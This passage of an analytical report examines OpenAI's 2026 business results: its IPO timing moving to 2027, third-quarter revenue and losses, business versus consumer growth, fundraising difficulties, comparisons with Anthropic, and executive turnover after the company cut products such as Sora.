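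The terms of the funding round gave OpenAI another reason to list its shares. Once OpenAI notified Amazon of its plans and publicly filed the registration document for a share sale, Amazon would have to pay any unpaid part of the $35 billion within weeks. SoftBank's last instalment could also arrive sooner if OpenAI listed, according to SoftBank's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026).

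In March, nobody outside the companies could know that Amazon would pay the full amount by July. For OpenAI, $35 billion depended on a listing or a milestone, almost a hundred times Sora's annual loss. If the cuts made a listing even slightly more likely, that could have mattered more to OpenAI's finances than the savings on video.

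## Did the narrower focus pay off by the end of 2026?

OpenAI's revenue from business customers doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, after it released new models and cut prices. But its losses kept rising. By December, its sales had stopped growing and it had put off a stock-market listing until 2027. Closing Sora and Instant Checkout can directly explain only a small part of these results.

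### How the listing moved to 2027

On 8 June OpenAI announced that it had submitted a confidential S-1, the registration statement a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it," the company said in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. OpenAI had not chosen a date for the share sale and warned that some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company. Anthropic had disclosed its own plans to go public a week earlier, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026).

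A confidential filing commits a company to little. The regulator's staff privately comment on the draft, and the company revises it. The company doesn't have to set a price or sell any shares, and it can drop the plan without publishing its accounts. It has to make the document public only when it is ready to market the shares. Anthropic published its filing on 2 November and listed less than three weeks later. Amazon's remaining investment in OpenAI depended on a public filing, so OpenAI's confidential draft did not trigger it.

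Within three weeks, on 26 June, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was considering delaying its IPO to 2027. Altman had reportedly rejected an earlier listing because he wanted a valuation of $1 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*). Shares in SoftBank, which expected to hold about $65 billion of OpenAI by October, fell by as much as 13%.

In August Friar told staff that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", or sooner if it kept growing fast. CNBC got the remarks from two people (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). Friar called a listing "a milestone, another fundraise" and said the March funding round let OpenAI choose when to list. On 15 September Altman ruled out a listing that year, saying "I would say not 2026" (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*).

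Around 1 December the Financial Times reported that OpenAI now expected to go public in the first half of 2027. Altman had already ruled out 2026, so the report narrowed the expected date without pushing it back, although EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) treated it as a new delay. The actual delay was from the fourth quarter of 2026, the earliest date CNBC's source had suggested in March.

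### Revenue and losses in the third quarter

OpenAI doesn't publish quarterly accounts, so its results become known mainly through leaks. It briefed investors on 10 November, and The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* first reported the revenue total. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by The Straits Times, gave the same number, citing a person familiar with the matter. Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports that The Wall Street Journal saw documents that also gave the losses. The main figures are therefore well supported, but they all come from what OpenAI told investors, not from audited accounts.

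Revenue rose by almost 50% from the second quarter's $6.7 billion, after growing by only 18% in that quarter. The adjusted operating loss also rose, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. This measure excludes the shares OpenAI gives its staff as pay, which cost another $2.6 billion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), in Chinese. Including that cost gives the $13.5 billion operating loss reported in Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026).

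On the adjusted measure, OpenAI lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from about $1.50 a quarter earlier, but its total loss grew. Its adjusted losses for the two quarters add up to $21 billion, about as much as its operating loss for all of 2025.

### Business customers and Codex

Friar said business revenue had doubled in a quarter while consumer revenue had grown by 20%, and that each now supplied half of the total (杨, 2026, *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*, in Chinese). From these figures, we can estimate how each side of the business grew. For the first column, we assume that the business share OpenAI reported in March, a little over 40%, applied to the whole quarter.

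| Estimated revenue in 2026, $ billion | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business customers | 2.3 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Consumers | 3.4 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| Total | 5.7 | 6.7 | 10.0 |

On these estimates, business customers accounted for about 75% of the growth in the third quarter. In March OpenAI had expected business revenue to catch up with consumer revenue by the end of the year, and this happened a quarter early.

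However, business revenue hardly grew in the second quarter, the first full quarter after the cuts. Brockman said on 4 November that the first half of the year had been hard. The Chinese-language article *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备* (吕, 2026) added that OpenAI had trailed Anthropic among businesses and that Codex had attracted limited attention.

That description of Codex is surprising, since OpenAI's count of its weekly users had more than tripled between early March and June. One possible explanation is that many of the new users paid little or nothing extra. Friar named coding as one source of the third quarter's growth, along with cybersecurity products and OpenAI's "dots" agents. Published accounts of her remarks include neither a newer count of Codex users nor its revenue, so it's unclear how much of the doubling came from coding.

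### Why did growth stop in the autumn?

On 3 December the Journal reported that OpenAI had ended November with annualised revenue of about $50 billion. That was roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's internal target, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. That shortfall implies a target of about $62 billion.

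The Journal's sources blamed the shortfall on the poor reception of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2. One early tester wrote that he "genuinely hated" parts of it and recommended an Anthropic model for coding instead, though he praised its ability to operate a computer. The model can explain only part of the shortfall, because OpenAI released it in mid-November, and both consumers and businesses had already spent less than the company expected in October, according to *OpenAI Trails Its Own Q4 Revenue Target by 20% as GPT-6.2 Stumbles* (Faisal, 2026).

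OpenAI's revenue can rise in the fourth quarter even if its annualised revenue stays flat. Sales grew during the third quarter, so annualised revenue was $50 billion by the end of September, well above the quarter's average of $40 billion. If it stayed there until the end of December, fourth-quarter revenue would be $12.5 billion, 25% more than in the third quarter.

Annualised revenue is also an uncertain measure. Landymore reported that OpenAI adds income from current subscriptions to a projection of customers' future usage based on recent usage. The company declined to explain its method to Forlini. If Landymore's account is right, a busy month for Codex or the API could raise the total even if customers later cut back.

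### The search for another $20 billion

OpenAI continued to seek funding after Friar said in August that it had flexibility. The Financial Times reported that in September the company first sought $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more. It later reduced its target to as much as $20 billion at $1.25 trillion.

Investors paid in the first $11 billion on 6 November, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). The rest was harder to raise, and by December OpenAI had given investors more time to commit. A financial adviser told the Financial Times that none of their firm's wealthy clients had shown interest. The adviser also described "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026).

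The lower target still values OpenAI at nearly 50% more than its March valuation of $852 billion. Investors' reluctance therefore shows that they objected to the new price, not that they thought OpenAI was worth less than before the cuts took effect.

OpenAI had enough cash for the near term. It held more than $130 billion at the end of September, according to *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026, in Korean). But The Information reported in the week of 30 November that the company expected to burn $45 billion in 2026, up from the $25 billion it had forecast in February. Even at the lower burn rates it forecast in February, $130 billion would run out before the end of 2028. OpenAI had also committed to spending about $750 billion on compute by the end of the decade.

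### How did OpenAI compare with Anthropic?

In the second quarter, Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time. In November Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest stock-market listing ever, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. By 4 December its shares were trading 45% above the listing price. The table compares the two companies in the third quarter.

| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
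|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Growth from the second quarter | almost 50% | about 47% |
| Operating loss | $13.5 billion | $567 million |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | +15% |
| Origin of the figures | Leaks from an investor briefing | A public filing |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue figures are not directly comparable. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud company. Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the cloud company's share as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of some such sales.

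The companies' different methods of calculating revenue caused confusion in the autumn. News outlets reported in September that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $70 billion, then learned in October that it was $50 billion. OpenAI had used Anthropic's method for the higher figure because investors wanted to compare the companies, so the $20 billion gap did not reflect lost sales.

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about 40% higher under Anthropic's method of counting revenue. The same increase would bring OpenAI's third-quarter revenue to roughly $14 billion, still about $3 billion less than Anthropic's. Anthropic's method adds the same amount to revenue and expenses, so it doesn't change the operating loss. The difference in accounting therefore doesn't explain why OpenAI's loss was much larger.

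Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. It had also signed computing deals that will cost hundreds of billions of dollars, so its small operating loss may grow. But Anthropic had built a larger business than OpenAI while offering few consumer products, which supports the argument OpenAI's leaders made in March. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI could get the same result by cutting products, since Anthropic had focused on businesses since much earlier and already had them as customers.

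### Who carried out the strategy?

Most of the executives who had been running OpenAI's products and sales in March changed jobs or left within five months. Simo's medical leave in April followed a relapse of a chronic condition that affects blood circulation, and she expected it to last several weeks. Axios reported further changes from the memo that put Brockman in charge of her product teams:

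- Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, moved to special projects, including a possible joint venture with private equity firms to distribute OpenAI's technology.
- Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, took on most of his duties.
- Kate Rouch, the chief marketing officer, stepped down to recover from cancer, and Gary Briggs, who had held the same job at Meta, replaced her temporarily.

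Lightcap left in August, a month after Simo became a part-time adviser. 钛媒体's *IPO前夜，OpenAI的「生意人」先走了* reports that three other leaders resigned on 17 April: Peebles, who led Sora; Kevin Weil, who led a project on AI for science; and Srinivas Narayanan, the technology chief for business applications. The article is labelled as AI-generated and wrongly lists Brockman among those who had left, so its details need caution. CNBC reported that a run of departures had made some investors nervous.

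Peebles and Weil ran projects outside the new priorities, so their departures fit the change of strategy. Narayanan and Lightcap worked on selling to businesses, which OpenAI had just made a priority. Their departures may have slowed the strategy in the spring, though no published account links them to the weak second quarter.

### New models, prices and contracts

Sora's chips could have produced only a small part of the third quarter's growth. The earlier estimate of $545 million a year is about $136 million a quarter, or 4% of the $3.3 billion increase in quarterly revenue. Sora's reported loss would have been about $92 million over the third quarter, less than OpenAI's average daily operating loss.

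OpenAI's executives credited most of the growth to new products. Brockman said growth had picked up after the GPT-5.6 Sol model launched in June, and that coding tools and ChatGPT Work, the general-purpose agent released in July, had helped. ChatGPT Work is the strongest evidence for the March strategy, because OpenAI launched it as part of the superapp, which resulted from Simo's push for focus.

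GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to link to the cuts. Spud, the model that reportedly received Sora's chips, was close to completion in March, so it was probably an earlier model. OpenAI might have released GPT-5.6 Sol in June even if it had kept the Sora app open.

Price cuts also helped OpenAI win business customers, according to Bloomberg, but they may have made its growth less profitable. If a company cuts its price by 40% and customers respond by using twice as much, its revenue rises by 20% but it needs twice the compute. The case for favouring these customers rested on higher revenue per unit of compute, and price cuts reduce that advantage unless running costs fall as quickly. OpenAI has not published the figures needed to check this.

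Friar said another cause was OpenAI's contract with Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, which had held OpenAI back from selling through other cloud companies. She said she had learned from Anthropic's success how valuable such sales could be. OpenAI was now free of the restriction, and she expected the main benefit in 2027. Some of Anthropic's lead in the first half of 2026 therefore came from having more ways to reach customers, which OpenAI could not have matched by closing Sora sooner.

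Competition also helps explain the autumn. Google released a well-received model, Gemini 4 Neon, in November, and Forlini cites data suggesting that Google was gaining market share. The data come from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models.

OpenAI also did not stay as narrowly focused as Simo had urged. By December it had returned to payments with ChatGPT Wallet, was reportedly discussing a new home for Sora and was promoting advertising and cybersecurity as new sources of revenue. A spokesperson told Forlini that OpenAI was becoming an "increasingly diversified business". Because the company started some projects while dropping others, it is even harder to isolate the effect of the cuts on its results since March.

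The evidence that the cuts did little harm is stronger. ChatGPT's weekly audience grew by a third between March and November, and its subscribers roughly doubled to more than 100 million. Consumer revenue grew more slowly than the number of subscribers, perhaps because many subscribers chose cheaper plans or joined late in the quarter. OpenAI might have grown even faster with video in ChatGPT or a better checkout.
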